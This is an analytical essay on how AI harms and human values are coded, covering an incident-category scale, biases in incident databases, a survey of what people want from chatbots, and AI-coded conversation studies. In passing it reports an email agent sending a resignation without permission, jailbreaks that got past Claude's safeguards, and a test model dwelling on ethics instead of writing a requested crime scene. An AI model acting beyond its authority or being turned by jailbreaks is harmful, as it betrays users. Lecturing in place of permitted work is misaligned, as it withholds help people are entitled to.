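Suppose a share *p* of all incidents fit none of the 12 categories. If the researchers picked the 281 incidents at random, the chance that every one would fit a category is (1 − *p*)²⁸¹. That chance is less than one in a million if *p* is 5%, and it rises to 5% if *p* is about 1.06%. The test therefore puts *p* below roughly 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Another 1,126 incidents of the same sort might still include about a dozen that fit none of the categories.

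A low rate of misfits is easy to get with broad categories. A scale with "bad AI behavior" as its only category would have passed the same test. One of this scale's categories, "Social Appropriateness and Low-Value Output", covers anything that breaks social norms or tells the user little of interest.

The 281 incidents had also passed through the same filter as the rest. If the researchers had left out a kind of harm because it wasn't on the risk list, it was missing from the held-back quarter too. Harms that nobody reported were also missing.

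The result also doesn't tell us much about new kinds of AI. None of the 12 categories covers a system that acts without permission, like the email assistant that sent the woman's resignation. The risk list included "Unsafe Agency", for models that can take actions without strict limits, but it isn't one of the final categories. Such incidents may have been rare when the researchers collected their cases. They have since become common enough for the editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms, to write rules for them. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to describe what an AI agent did with its authority, such as deleting files, changing an account or starting a transaction. A coder could force these incidents into "Improper Interaction", and the scale would continue to look saturated for a while.

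### How an event becomes an incident

The researchers took some of their cases from public incident databases, so the scale depends partly on what those databases contain. The AI Incident Database began with a series of Google searches. Its founders opened promising links from the first three pages of results and left out anything hypothetical, academic or without real harm. Today members of the public submit reports, and editors decide whether they qualify.

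Under the editors' guide, an incident must be a specific event in which an AI system contributed, or nearly contributed, to harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. The guide normally excludes laboratory demonstrations, clearly labelled satire, and errors that stay in testing or in a private draft. A court case invented by a chatbot counts as an incident if a lawyer cites it in a court filing, but normally not if the lawyer checks the citation and deletes it. The number of incidents in the database therefore depends on how careful users are as well as on how the chatbot behaves.

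The scale's standard for what counts as an incident was less strict. Its examples include Norman, an image-describing system that a team at MIT deliberately trained on gory material from Reddit, and a chatbot's advice that the usual way to melt an egg is on a stove or in a microwave. Atherton and McGregor would presumably reject the egg example unless someone had been harmed while following the advice.

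Accepted incidents are still allegations, and Atherton and McGregor stress that inclusion in the database isn't a ruling on whether a claim is true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable. A coder who works from a short summary is therefore working from an editor's condensed version of a journalist's account of what went wrong.

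AIAAIC, by contrast, started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, and it collects controversies as well as incidents, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. A company worried about its reputation wants to know about anything that makes people angry, whether or not it hurt anyone, so a coder who treats every entry as a harm may be coding public anger instead.

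*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an event has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and then blame it on AI. A record has to exist and reach a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. The chances of passing each filter multiply. As a hypothetical example, if one kind of event had a 90% chance of passing each filter and another had a 50% chance, the database would include about 53% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second. The first kind would then look more than 30 times as common, even if the two were equally frequent.

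The framework's example of a case that easily becomes an incident report is an American chatbot that produces something shocking, goes viral and prompts its maker to issue a statement. Its contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that marks down people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. None of those people can afford to sue, and no journalist notices. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone ever naming the pattern.

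Other researchers have found the sort of skew that this would lead one to expect.

- In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), the United States accounts for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents. Britain is next with 6.5%.
- *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that databases miss whatever the media don't cover and contain too many cases about large, English-speaking AI companies.
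- *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media ever reach the AI Incident Database. Often one prolific person submits many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter stopped looking when new articles had nothing interesting to add, or when time ran out.
- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that reports rise when the public is paying attention to AI and may fall off as AI becomes routine. A fall in reports of invented citations could just mean that editors had got bored of them.

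Atherton and McGregor say much the same about their own database, and warn that a lack of records doesn't show a lack of incidents.

An unrepresentative database would invalidate any claim about how common each harm is, but it matters less for the scale's list of categories. A coder needs only a few reports of voice-cloning fraud to make a category for it, and the category would be the same if the database had ten times too many. The list will be incomplete, though, if a kind of harm is missing from the data or so rare that nobody gives it a label.

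Incident reports are most likely to miss harms that develop slowly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, suggests that incident data favour sudden, shocking events that end up in court. When a child gradually comes to depend on a chatbot, there is rarely an event that anyone could report. None of the incidents includes a child's own account, since each came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

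The scale's data include an example of how this can happen. The first case in the coding table is a man whom ChatGPT reportedly led into addiction and depression before giving him instructions for suicide. The coders labelled it "Encouraging Suicide and High-Risk Behaviors", which leaves out the addiction, even though the addiction was only recorded because of how it ended. The earlier risk list mentions over-reliance that weakens people's ability to think and decide for themselves. None of the 12 categories mentions this, although "Improper Interaction" covers chatbots that present themselves as too human.

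Better reporting could fill some of these gaps. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. If lenders had to report on their credit models, somebody might notice the postcodes. But mandatory reporting works only for harms the lender recognises, and would do little for the child.

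### Who put the layers in order

The researchers rank the categories in three layers. They treat the bottom layer as a minimum for every AI system and expect the values in the top layer to vary between cultures. They write that dialogue lets people "negotiate non-negotiable human safety boundaries". Presumably they mean that people should first agree on the boundaries and then stick to them.

The ranking can't have come from the number of incidents. The most common risk types in the repository are disinformation and hallucinations, impersonation and fraud, and damage to people's reputation and dignity. False information and fraud are in the middle layer of the scale, but a ranking by frequency would have put them at the bottom, with the non-negotiable things.

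The scale might reflect how serious the harms are. But while an incident report can establish that a man was poisoned or that a widow lost $287,000 to a fake admiral, the coders had to judge for themselves which is worse, and how much fraud it takes to outweigh a poisoning. Relying on their judgement becomes a problem when people disagree about which harm is worse. Most people would agree that staying alive matters more than being spared a dull answer.

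For example, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and questioned how many people died in the Holocaust. The coders put this under hate speech, in the bottom layer. When ChatGPT made up an event called "Holocaust by drowning", they put it under historical sensitivities, in the top layer. One can defend the difference, since Grok was spreading hatred and ChatGPT was apparently just wrong. But a Holocaust museum might well consider both non-negotiable. Someone who lost a job because of a biased program might ask why discrimination is in the middle layer instead of the bottom one. "Universal Alignment and Integrity" also includes copyright infringement, based on cases such as Studio Ghibli's demand that OpenAI stop training on its films, though many people who value honesty think copyright is a bad idea.

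The range of countries in the repository doesn't make the ranking international either. Most of the incidents come from the United States, followed by China, Britain and Australia, with smaller numbers from many other countries. The researchers admit that this distribution partly reflects media coverage and reporting practices, but they also take it as a sign that the concern is shared around the world. It shows that generative AI causes trouble in many countries, but people in Kenya and the United States could suffer the same fraud and still disagree about whether it is worse than blasphemy.

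The researchers don't claim to have settled any of this. They call the scale "a practical and extensible framework" and say it doesn't resolve moral disagreements between cultures. They also say that their repository may miss underreported risks, and that they used the initial risk list to find incidents, not to classify values. The scale seems useful as a checklist for a company that wants to know what has gone wrong with other companies' chatbots, but the 1,126 incidents aren't evidence that its layers are in the right order.

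### Scoring chatbots with the scale

The 266 test cases are prompts based on the categories, written for text, image, video and audio systems, each with a note describing a safe response. The researchers ran only the text tests. They gave each prompt to each model three times and had a language model, GPT-5.2, score the answers from 0 to 10. This produced 1,620 scores, which works out to 90 prompts for each of six models.

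Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 scored about equally well across the 12 categories, while DeepSeek-v3's scores varied the most. The models generally scored higher on the bottom layer than on bias and disinformation, and their scores were markedly lower on politics. GPT-5.2 also graded all the models' answers, including its own. The companies have since released newer models, so these results don't show how current chatbots behave.

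Three researchers reviewed 648 of the scores and changed 17, or 2.6%. They take this as a sign that GPT-5.2 and human judges largely agree. But the reviewers could see the existing scores and were looking for ones that seemed wrong, and it's easier to accept a score than to reach the same one independently.

The scores that the reviewers changed show more about the values behind the test. One prompt asked for an anatomically detailed stabbing for a crime novel. The model's output dwelt on the ethical problems of the request, and GPT-5.2 scored it 1. The reviewers raised the score to 7 because the model had shown ethical reasoning or concern for safety. Another prompt asked for a romance between an older man and a "young girl". The model made her 22, and GPT-5.2 scored the output 10. The reviewers lowered the score because the model hadn't explicitly stated that it couldn't write sexual content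 about minors.

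## Thematic coding of what people say they want from AI

Incident reports only cover AI that went wrong, so a developer can't learn from them whether people would like a chatbot to tell jokes, hold opinions or sound like a friend. To find out, somebody has to ask people and interpret their answers. Many researchers interpret them with thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding and describing patterns of meaning across a set of texts. Unlike grounded theory, thematic analysis doesn't have to produce a theory.

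### What counts as a theme

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published the best-known guide to thematic analysis in 2006. Their procedure has six phases:

1. Read the data until they are familiar.
2. Code the passages that bear on the research question.
3. Construct possible themes from the codes.
4. Review these themes against the data, and merge, split or drop the ones that don't hold up.
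5. Define each remaining theme and name it.
6. Write the report.

In thematic coding, researchers use the word "theme" for two different things. Suppose three people write that a chatbot should "use official statistics", "let me hear both sides" and "stop lying to me". An analyst could put all three under "truth". According to the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*, a guide to Braun and Clarke's approach, that would be a domain summary, because the answers share a topic but not a meaning. A theme in Braun and Clarke's sense needs a central idea that connects the passages, which can be about different topics. "Stop lying to me" might belong with "don't sell my data" and "don't pretend to be my friend", under a theme such as "people suspect that the chatbot works for somebody else".

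Braun and Clarke sort thematic analysis into three versions. In the coding-reliability version, researchers write a codebook, have several people apply it separately and calculate how well they agree. Their themes are usually domain summaries, and they treat a coder's personal outlook as a source of error. Codebook versions, such as template and framework analysis, also tend to produce domain summaries but put less weight on agreement scores. In Braun and Clarke's own version, reflexive thematic analysis, themes are shared meanings that the analyst constructs fairly late. Analysts examine and use their own outlook, so two who arrive at different themes haven't necessarily made a mistake.

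A percentage makes sense in the first two versions. If "truth" is a topic, the analyst can count the people who brought it up. It's harder to count people who expressed a suspicion that the analyst pieced together from remarks about lying, data and friendship.

### Truth under one code

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale began their study of the 1,500 PRISM answers with reflexive coding, without a fixed list, and finished with a codebook. They chose ValueCompass over other existing frameworks, including scales for how human a machine seems, because it covered more of what respondents had mentioned. For each value on the list, the coder entered 1 if the respondent wanted it, −1 if the respondent wanted the opposite, and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders agreed only moderately.

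The ten values that respondents most often asked for were these:

| Code | Share who wanted it | What they typically asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 49% | Facts, accuracy, sources |
| Helpful, friendship, love | 23% | Kindness, patience, empathy |
| Utility | 22% | Information and help with tasks |
| Polite | 22% | Respect, no harsh language |
| National security, family | 21% | No harm to users or other people |
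| Interpretability | 19% | Short answers in plain language |
| Prudent | 18% | Admitting uncertainty, asking questions back |
| Customisation | 12% | Different behaviour for different settings or users |
| Equality, social justice | 12% | Fairness, no discrimination |
| Varied life, diversity | 10% | Several viewpoints |

Most of the 49% only used words like "factual", "accurate" or "correct", so it is unclear what they would count as a fact. Of the minority who explained what they meant, some asked for sources, expert consensus or unpopular views. Others wanted the AI to collect information from all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and a smaller group trusted procedures such as peer review and fact-checking.

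Respondents who want a truthful AI often want the same answer, and presumably all of them want the right boiling point of water. But suppose a user asks whether a herbal remedy cures migraine, and the experts say no. A respondent who trusts experts wants the chatbot to say no, while one who wants all sides would like to hear from the remedy's supporters too. One who wants unpopular knowledge may suspect that the experts are suppressing something. A developer who reads "truthful, 49%" and decides to make a chatbot truthful still has to choose how it should answer such a question.

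The study's largest category is a domain summary in Braun and Clarke's sense, and a reflexive analyst might have grouped the same answers differently. Respondents who wanted all sides of a question often wanted to form their own opinions. Under a different code, "influential", 18% of respondents opposed an AI that pushes a view or is biased, and one of their reasons was that the human should decide. Under a third, "social order", a respondent who disliked content restrictions wanted to judge for themselves what was offensive. The theme "let me decide" appears in all three codes, and it would be more useful to a developer than "truthful" because it suggests a way to handle the migraine question. But it has no percentage, and another analyst might not have seen it.

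### A friend or a machine

Respondents disagreed about whether AI should seem human. Of the 229 who mentioned it, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. One wanted to feel as if they were talking to a real person. Another conceded that AI has no feelings but thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the AI to keep its distance or worried that it might replace human relationships, and at least one found the idea "very creepy".

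Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale measure such disagreement with a controversy score, the smaller of the two camps divided by everyone who mentioned the value:

controversy = min(*n*⁺, *n*⁻) / *n*

Here *n*⁺ is the number in favour, *n*⁻ the number against, and *n* the total including mixed answers. The score is 0 when everyone is on one side and 0.5 when the camps are equal. Human likeness scores 76/229, or about 0.33, and truthfulness scores 0. The most controversial value is "spiritual life", which scores 0.5 from one respondent in favour and one against, so the score has to be read alongside the number of mentions, which the researchers supply.

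The 131 may also include people who didn't want a humanlike machine. The researchers report that the most common request under this code was for the AI to be "friendly", "warm" or "kind", or not to sound like a robot. But someone can want a friendly tone from a program that never pretends to be human. With a stricter rule for coding "friendly", the two groups might have been closer in size.

### Labels made for people

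The label in the fifth row of the table, "national security, family", could mislead a reader who hasn't seen the codebook. The codebook defines this value as keeping people free from danger or threat, and the researchers applied it to more than a fifth of respondents. They used it for answers that asked the AI to warn users before violent content, or not to encourage self-harm, help terrorists or spread misinformation. Five respondents mentioned Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, and one mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer from the *Terminator* films.

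The label presumably comes from older lists of human values, on which people rate the safety of their country and their family. "Safety" would have been a better name here, because fewer people would misunderstand the 21% figure.

The word "interpretability" is likely to mislead AI researchers, who normally use it for the study of what goes on inside a model. Most of the 19% just wanted text that was easy to read, although a few asked the AI to be open about its methods or sources. The figure would therefore be poor support for a laboratory's interpretability research.

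Some of the zeros in the results have a similar explanation. No respondent asked for "democracy", which is defined as "participate in democracy", something few people want a chatbot to do. Nobody asked for "wealth" either, but the codebook defines it as earning money for the AI's developers, and the one respondent who raised the subject was against it. Researchers have tried out these categories in many cultures, but they come from a theory of what people value in their own lives. When a researcher applies them to a machine, some of the questions change completely and some stop making sense.

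### Fewer than three values per answer

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that "different people want different things", and point out that respondents requested most values less than a quarter of the time. The disagreements over human likeness and content restrictions support this conclusion, but the low percentages don't, because the survey's format guaranteed them.

The average answer was 40 words long. The table of results adds up to roughly 4,160 positive codes, or about 2.8 per respondent, so the percentages for all the values sum to about 280%. At most eleven values could therefore have reached 25%. The codebook had about fifty, so around forty were bound to fall below 25%, even if all 1,500 people had identical wishes and each happened to write down a different three.

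Silence about a value therefore doesn't show indifference to it. Thirty respondents asked for privacy, seven gave mixed or unclear answers, four wanted the opposite, and 1,459 didn't mention it. If the researchers had asked everyone directly, the share who wanted privacy could have been anywhere from 2% to 99%. The true figure is surely far above 2%, since most people would object to a chatbot that passed on their medical questions. Similarly, the 49% who asked for truthfulness is a minimum. No respondent asked for an untruthful AI, and the other half may have thought truthfulness too obvious to mention.

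The researchers describe the answers as "top of mind" preferences and acknowledge that people may leave out what they already take for granted. They were also surprised at how many respondents asked for politeness, since most chatbots are already polite. So people don't always leave out what they already have.

The coder's own views affect how much weight the conclusion should get. In a statement about her background, she writes that her decolonial outlook leads her to distrust universalist claims, so she was likely to welcome a finding that people's values differ. In reflexive analysis, such a statement helps readers see which patterns the analyst may have been quick to notice. Here it is a reason to trust the quoted disagreements, which anyone can read, more than the interpretation of the low percentages.

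### Saying and doing

Coding what people say they want from AI assumes that their answers are informative. Jerolmack and Khan (2014), in *Talk Is Cheap*, argue that sociologists rely far too much on such answers. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in real situations from what they say about themselves.

In the 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, visiting 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds. Only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a later study, Pager and Quillian compared what employers said in a survey about hiring a black ex-offender with what they did when such men applied. Going by the survey answers, 61.7% of employers would call the applicant back, but the actual rate was 14.7%.

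LaPiere's innkeepers behaved better than they said they would, and the employers behaved worse, so a researcher can't correct for the gap by discounting every answer by a standard amount. Jerolmack and Khan also don't think the innkeepers or employers were necessarily lying. They cite Dean and Whyte's example of a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, then goes shopping with a friend she competes with and buys a dress she can't afford. Dean and Whyte see no point in asking whether her statement or her purchase shows her real attitude, since each arose in a different situation.

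People who say in a paid survey that they want a truthful chatbot might still prefer a flattering one when they use it. PRISM allows a rough check, because its participants also chatted with language models and chose between their replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read 50 of these conversations, picked at random, and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user chose the reply with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed correct replies about Covid vaccines as propaganda.

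These users may still have wanted the truth. Someone who picks a reply with a wrong figure has probably not noticed the error, and the vaccine sceptic no doubt thought the chatbot was the one avoiding the truth. What people do is therefore also ambiguous evidence of what they want. This is awkward for AI companies, which depend heavily on such evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, people choose the better of two replies and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they chose, but the choice doesn't show why they made it.

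Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that whether attitudes match behaviour is too narrow a question. Interviews can also show how people categorise the world, whom they look down on, and what they hope for or imagine. An observer might wait a long time for some of this to come up unprompted. The observer may also miss things that affect what people do, such as a prison record or a family that would help in an emergency.

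Jerolmack and Khan concede that interviews reveal desires and moral expectations, and that surveys sometimes predict behaviour well, as with voting. They want researchers either to say plainly that they are studying talk, or to show that this kind of talk predicts conduct. The PRISM study mostly meets that standard, because it asked what an AI should ideally be like and the researchers mainly report the answers as ideals. A company would commit the fallacy if it used the 49% to forecast which chatbot people will pay for.

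The defence of interviews applies less well to the PRISM answers, though. When Ann Swidler interviewed middle-class Americans about love, she gave them imaginary cases, asked for examples and sometimes challenged their reasoning. She found that people could draw on several contradictory arguments about the same thing. They thought about love one way when deciding whether to commit to someone, and quite differently when trying to keep a relationship going. A respondent who types 40 words into a box isn't questioned in this way. One complained that chatbots obscure the truth about "race and IQ", and there was no interviewer to ask what they thought the truth was.

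Even a perfect record of what people say and do would not settle how a chatbot should respond to them. Suppose a user has told the chatbot that she wants to stick to a budget, and now she asks where to buy a dress. The record would include both her stated goal and her shopping, but the developer would still have to decide which one the chatbot should serve, and so whether it should mention the budget.

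### Passages without their surroundings

Richard Biernacki, in *Reinventing Evidence in Social Inquiry* (2012), objects to the coding itself. He thinks that the meaning of a passage depends on its context, and that coding replaces that context with a label. The blog Waggish, in a review calling the book often incisive and sometimes frustrating, says his complaint is that researchers lump unlike things together under one label, often in whatever way suits their purpose.

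The PRISM codes count both a respondent who objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and one who objected to a "woke/liberal" viewpoint as opponents of influence and bias. But if a developer retrained a chatbot to please either of them, the other would probably complain that the bias had got worse.

The code for "social order", which covers the restrictions that developers put on AI, also groups people who have little in common. One respondent wrote that AI should allow "supposed 'hate speech'". Another said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their own suicidal thoughts. This second respondent had also wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and was frustrated when a chatbot refused to play the parent. Both criticized restrictions, but a reader who sees only a number for "social order" can't tell that one of them wanted help with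 a frightening conversation.

Biernacki would rather have researchers interpret a few texts closely, using what the sociologist Max Weber called ideal types, which are deliberately simplified pictures to compare with real cases. For the PRISM answers, a researcher might describe a pure "free speech" user, who opposes all restrictions on principle, and then ask how each critic compares with this figure. The second respondent would differ a lot, and the researcher would have to explain how.

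Hall, in *Methodologies, the Lifeworld, and Institutions in Cultural Sociology*, calls Biernacki's critique of particular coding practices "devastating" but his general argument "cautionary rather than decisive". Biernacki examines a few prominent studies, and by his own principles one can't generalise from selected examples. Hall also mentions researchers such as John Mohr, who analyse how meanings cluster together instead of counting them one by one. Researchers could use this approach on the PRISM data to check what else the critics of restrictions asked for. If some also wanted empathy and others wanted "politically incorrect" facts, the analysis would separate the two groups.

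Another, simpler reply is that we know about the suicide book because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded the answers, went back to the ones under "social order" and reported what they found. They used the code as an index, which does no harm as long as people still read the answers it points to. Biernacki's criticism applies fully once the table of percentages circulates without the quotations, as lists of values tend to do.

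### Which people, and how many

A respondent's answer can also be clear in context and still tell us little about anyone else. In *"How Many Cases Do I Need?"* (2009), the sociologist Mario Luis Small advises researchers who have only a few cases, not chosen at random, against imitating surveys. Thirty interviews are too few for useful percentages, and the people who agree to talk may differ from those who refuse. Small suggests treating cases more like a series of experiments, each refining what the researcher learned from the last. He also allows that a single case can establish that something exists.

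One clear answer is enough to refute the claim that nobody holds a certain view. One respondent asked for "false compassion", so a designer would be wrong to assume that no sensible person wants an AI to fake empathy on the grounds that the user would know it was fake. This would be true even in a survey of twelve people, but one answer can't show whether the wish is common or unique to that person.

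For that, one needs a percentage, and a percentage from a suitable sample. If PRISM had been a random sample of some population, the 49% for truthfulness would have a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,500) ≈ 0.025,

or about two and a half points either way. But the formula assumes random selection, and PRISM's respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers. The survey included British and American groups that matched the census, which helps with things the census records. It doesn't help if people who answer online surveys for money differ from their neighbours in what they want from a computer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also say that the respondents come from only one country in Africa and two in South America, which is hard to square with the total of 75.

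The results seem to depend on who was surveyed. With other characteristics held constant, people with a graduate or professional degree were about 11 percentage points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. Men were about 12 points less likely than other respondents to ask for kindness and friendship. The researchers ran these comparisons to look for patterns rather than to test a hypothesis, so some of the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, a survey with more Latin Americans and fewer graduates would have produced a figure below 49% for truthfulness, even if no one's views had changed.

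The wording of the question matters too. The question asked for "characteristics, personality traits or features", which invites people to describe a chatbot as if it were a person. It also asked how the AI should adapt to different contexts, giving professional assistance and storytelling as examples. Many of the answers under "customisation" distinguished between professional settings and storytelling. The 12% for that value comes from 1,500 people who had just read this suggestion. If the question had mentioned hospitals and courtrooms instead, more of them might have mentioned privacy.

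## Coding carried out by AI models

One person could code the 1,500 short answers in the PRISM study, but not the 308,210 Claude conversations in *Values in the Wild*. At two minutes each, the conversations would take one reader more than 10,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work.

Huang and colleagues instead used an AI coder, a language model that assigns or invents codes. An AI coder can process enormous amounts of text without tiring. But its developer has trained it to prefer some kinds of answer to others, which complicates using it to identify the values in an answer.

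### How Claude arrived at 3,307 values

The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each one on a four-point scale from objective to subjective. A question about the chemical formula for photosynthesis belongs at the objective end, and one about whether to leave a tech job for a rural homestead belongs at the subjective end. The researchers kept the conversations rated at the two more subjective levels, which made up 44% of the total.

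A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each remaining conversation and listed the values that the chatbot expressed, in one to four words each. The researchers gave it no codebook, but told it to look for places where the chatbot helped users pursue their own values, brought in considerations the user hadn't mentioned, or redirected a request.

In one conversation from a public dataset, a user wants a shorter title for an online listing of fake mousse cakes, and the chatbot supplies one. Claude labeled the exchange "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". With a stricter prompt to count only values the chatbot had stated outright, Claude found none.

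The next step was to sort the labels. A separate program turned each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that places labels with similar meanings close together. The researchers grouped these with a standard procedure called *k*-means:

1. Choose the number of groups, *k*, and place *k* centre points among the labels.
2. Put each label in the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the labels in its group.
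4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing groups.

Haiku suggested names for the clusters, merged names that were nearly the same, and assigned each value to the cluster whose name fitted best. This sorted the 3,307 values into 266 clusters. The same process then grouped those into 26 larger clusters, and the 26 into five, which the researchers called practical, epistemic (to do with knowledge), social, protective and personal values. Finally, the researchers reviewed every cluster and rewrote names that were unclear or wrong.

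The researchers set the number of groups at five in advance. If they had asked for eight, they would presumably have got eight, with equally sensible names. Each group's share, such as 31.4% for practical values and 13.9% for protective ones, also depends on that choice.

This is inductive coding without two steps that Glaser considered essential, comparing each new case with earlier ones and stopping to write memos. Claude could do neither because it read each conversation without having seen the others. That kept it from committing to a theory halfway through, as Glaser's analysts do, but it also meant that nobody kept the labels consistent. The ten values that users most often expressed include "clarity", "clear communication", "directness" and "simplicity", each with its own percentage. A human coder would probably have merged some of these early on.

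Small differences between prompts also changed the results. When Claude listed the values that users stated explicitly, it found some in 45.1% of the conversations. In a separate task, it judged how the chatbot responded to values that users expressed or strongly implied, and it found such values in 64.3%. Neither figure is wrong, but anyone who quotes one should also quote its prompt.

### What the reviewers could catch

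Huang and colleagues report that six reviewers checked Claude's labels on 80 conversations. The labels for the chatbot's values matched human judgement 98.8% of the time, which presumably means 79 of the 80. Agreement was lower for users' values (93.8%) and for whether the chatbot had supported or resisted those values (90%).

The reviewers thought of the values they would have listed themselves, then checked that Claude's list covered these and that its reasoning neither missed much nor read too much into the conversation. This would expose a coder that invented values or overlooked obvious ones, but not one that consistently chose one reasonable label over another. Suppose Claude had coded the conversation about the tenant's deposit and written "honesty" for the chatbot's apology. A reviewer who would have written "accountability" might well have accepted "honesty", and the count for honesty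 would have gone up by one. The check on GPT-5.2's value safety scores had a similar limitation, since those reviewers could also see the model's verdict first.

The researchers didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed, and they list this as a limitation. The sample was also small, so one failure in 80 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of almost 7%, or about 21,000 of the 308,210 conversations.

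Even that calculation holds only if the 80 conversations resembled the rest. They came from users who had submitted them as feedback, because the privacy rules didn't allow human reviewers to read the main sample. People tend to send feedback when an answer has delighted or annoyed them, so conversations that did neither were probably underrepresented.

Outside researchers work under the same rules. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies with the tool behind *Values in the Wild*, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. They received summaries and totals, while Anthropic kept the raw conversations on its own servers. Anthropic has good reasons for this, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. But it means sceptics can't check the labels against the texts, which was part of the appeal of coded lists.

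A tougher test is to compare the model's labels with labels that people assigned without seeing the model's. For a different study, Anthropic tested an AI classifier this way on public datasets, having it judge whether the writer's feelings were positive or negative. It correctly labelled 92.4% of a sample of film reviews and 84.1% of another set of texts. On tweets, where "neutral" was a third option, it was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best systems. Judging whether somebody liked a film is surely easier than judging which values an answer expresses, so it would be surprising if blind human coders matched Claude's value labels 98.8% of the time.

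The percentages for single values are also easy to misread. "Helpfulness" was the most common, coded in 23.4% of conversations, but those can't be the only ones in which Claude was helpful. The reviewers had trouble telling ordinary helpfulness from the exceptional kind, and the researchers decided to count both. The figure therefore shows how often the coder thought helpfulness worth mentioning, much as the 49% for truthfulness in the PRISM study shows how many people thought to write it down.

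### When Claude codes Claude

Versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 91% of the original sample of conversations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the coding. Huang and colleagues found that many of the values fit the "helpful, harmless, honest" aim of Claude's training, which they take as a sign that the model generally behaves as intended.

Frequent coding of helpfulness could also result from the coder having the same training as the model it is coding. A model trained to be helpful has learned what its developer means by helpfulness, and may find it too readily. The researchers raise this possibility, but add that familiarity could make the coding more accurate, since Claude may be better at recognising the principles behind its own answers. Both effects could be present, and the conversations alone aren't enough to determine which is larger.

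Anthropic's aim of making its models helpful, honest and harmless is also broad enough to fit most decent behaviour. The researchers place "accessibility" under helpfulness and "elderly welfare" under harmlessness. A good librarian or pharmacist would meet all three standards, so behaviour that meets them need not result from Anthropic's training.

Researchers could learn more by giving the same conversations to another company's model and to people who don't know which chatbot wrote the answers. They could also have Claude code the answers of a lazy, evasive chatbot. If Claude also found "helpfulness" in 23% of those answers, we would learn very little from the label.

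Some of the findings don't depend so much on the coder's tastes. The researchers compared how often each value appeared in a given kind of task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. For a value *i* and a task *j*, they calculated

*r* = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E*(1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *p*ⱼ)),

where *O* is the observed count, *E* is the expected count, and *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ are the shares of all the observations that involve the value and the task. Anything above 4.33 counted as significant. "Historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events scored 24.55. A coder that overused this label equally everywhere would have raised the expected count as well as the observed one, so a uniform bias can't explain the result. A bias that varied with the task could. A coder that expects to find "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice may find them there more often than in a discussion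 of tax law, whatever the chatbot wrote.

Claude also found unflattering values when coding its own conversations. It identified "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", each in less than 0.16% of the conversations. These labels led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, in which users had got round the model's safeguards, and they passed the cases on to Anthropic's safety teams.

It is also unclear whose values some labels describe. If a user asks for a prayer and the chatbot writes one, Claude may label the conversation "religious devotion". Devotion shaped the text, but the chatbot might have written an equally good prayer for another religion. The researchers concede that in this example it is hard to say the chatbot holds the value.

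### Interviews with 80,508 people

AI models can also code what people say they want. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), Claude both conducted and coded the interviews. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about their hopes and fears. It received 80,508 interviews from 159 countries, in 70 languages.

The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and followed up on the answers. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody questions a survey respondent who types a 40-word answer. Many people began by saying they wanted to be more productive. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. One office worker in Colombia had used the time AI saved to cook with their mother.

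But the follow-up question also affected the coding. Claude coded the hope behind the person's first answer, which the follow-up was meant to draw out. If it had coded the first answer, that person would have counted as someone who wanted to work faster. An interviewer who keeps asking people what they really want will probably hear less about tasks like email and more about family.

Anthropic (2025) had already tested the interviewer on 1,250 professionals, in conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers included their hypotheses about each group in the interviewer's instructions, a practice Glaser would have strongly opposed. All 125 of the artists, writers and other creative workers said that they wanted to stay in control of their work. They may have been unanimous because the interviewer brought the subject up, which anyone can check in the transcripts that the company published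 with the participants' consent.

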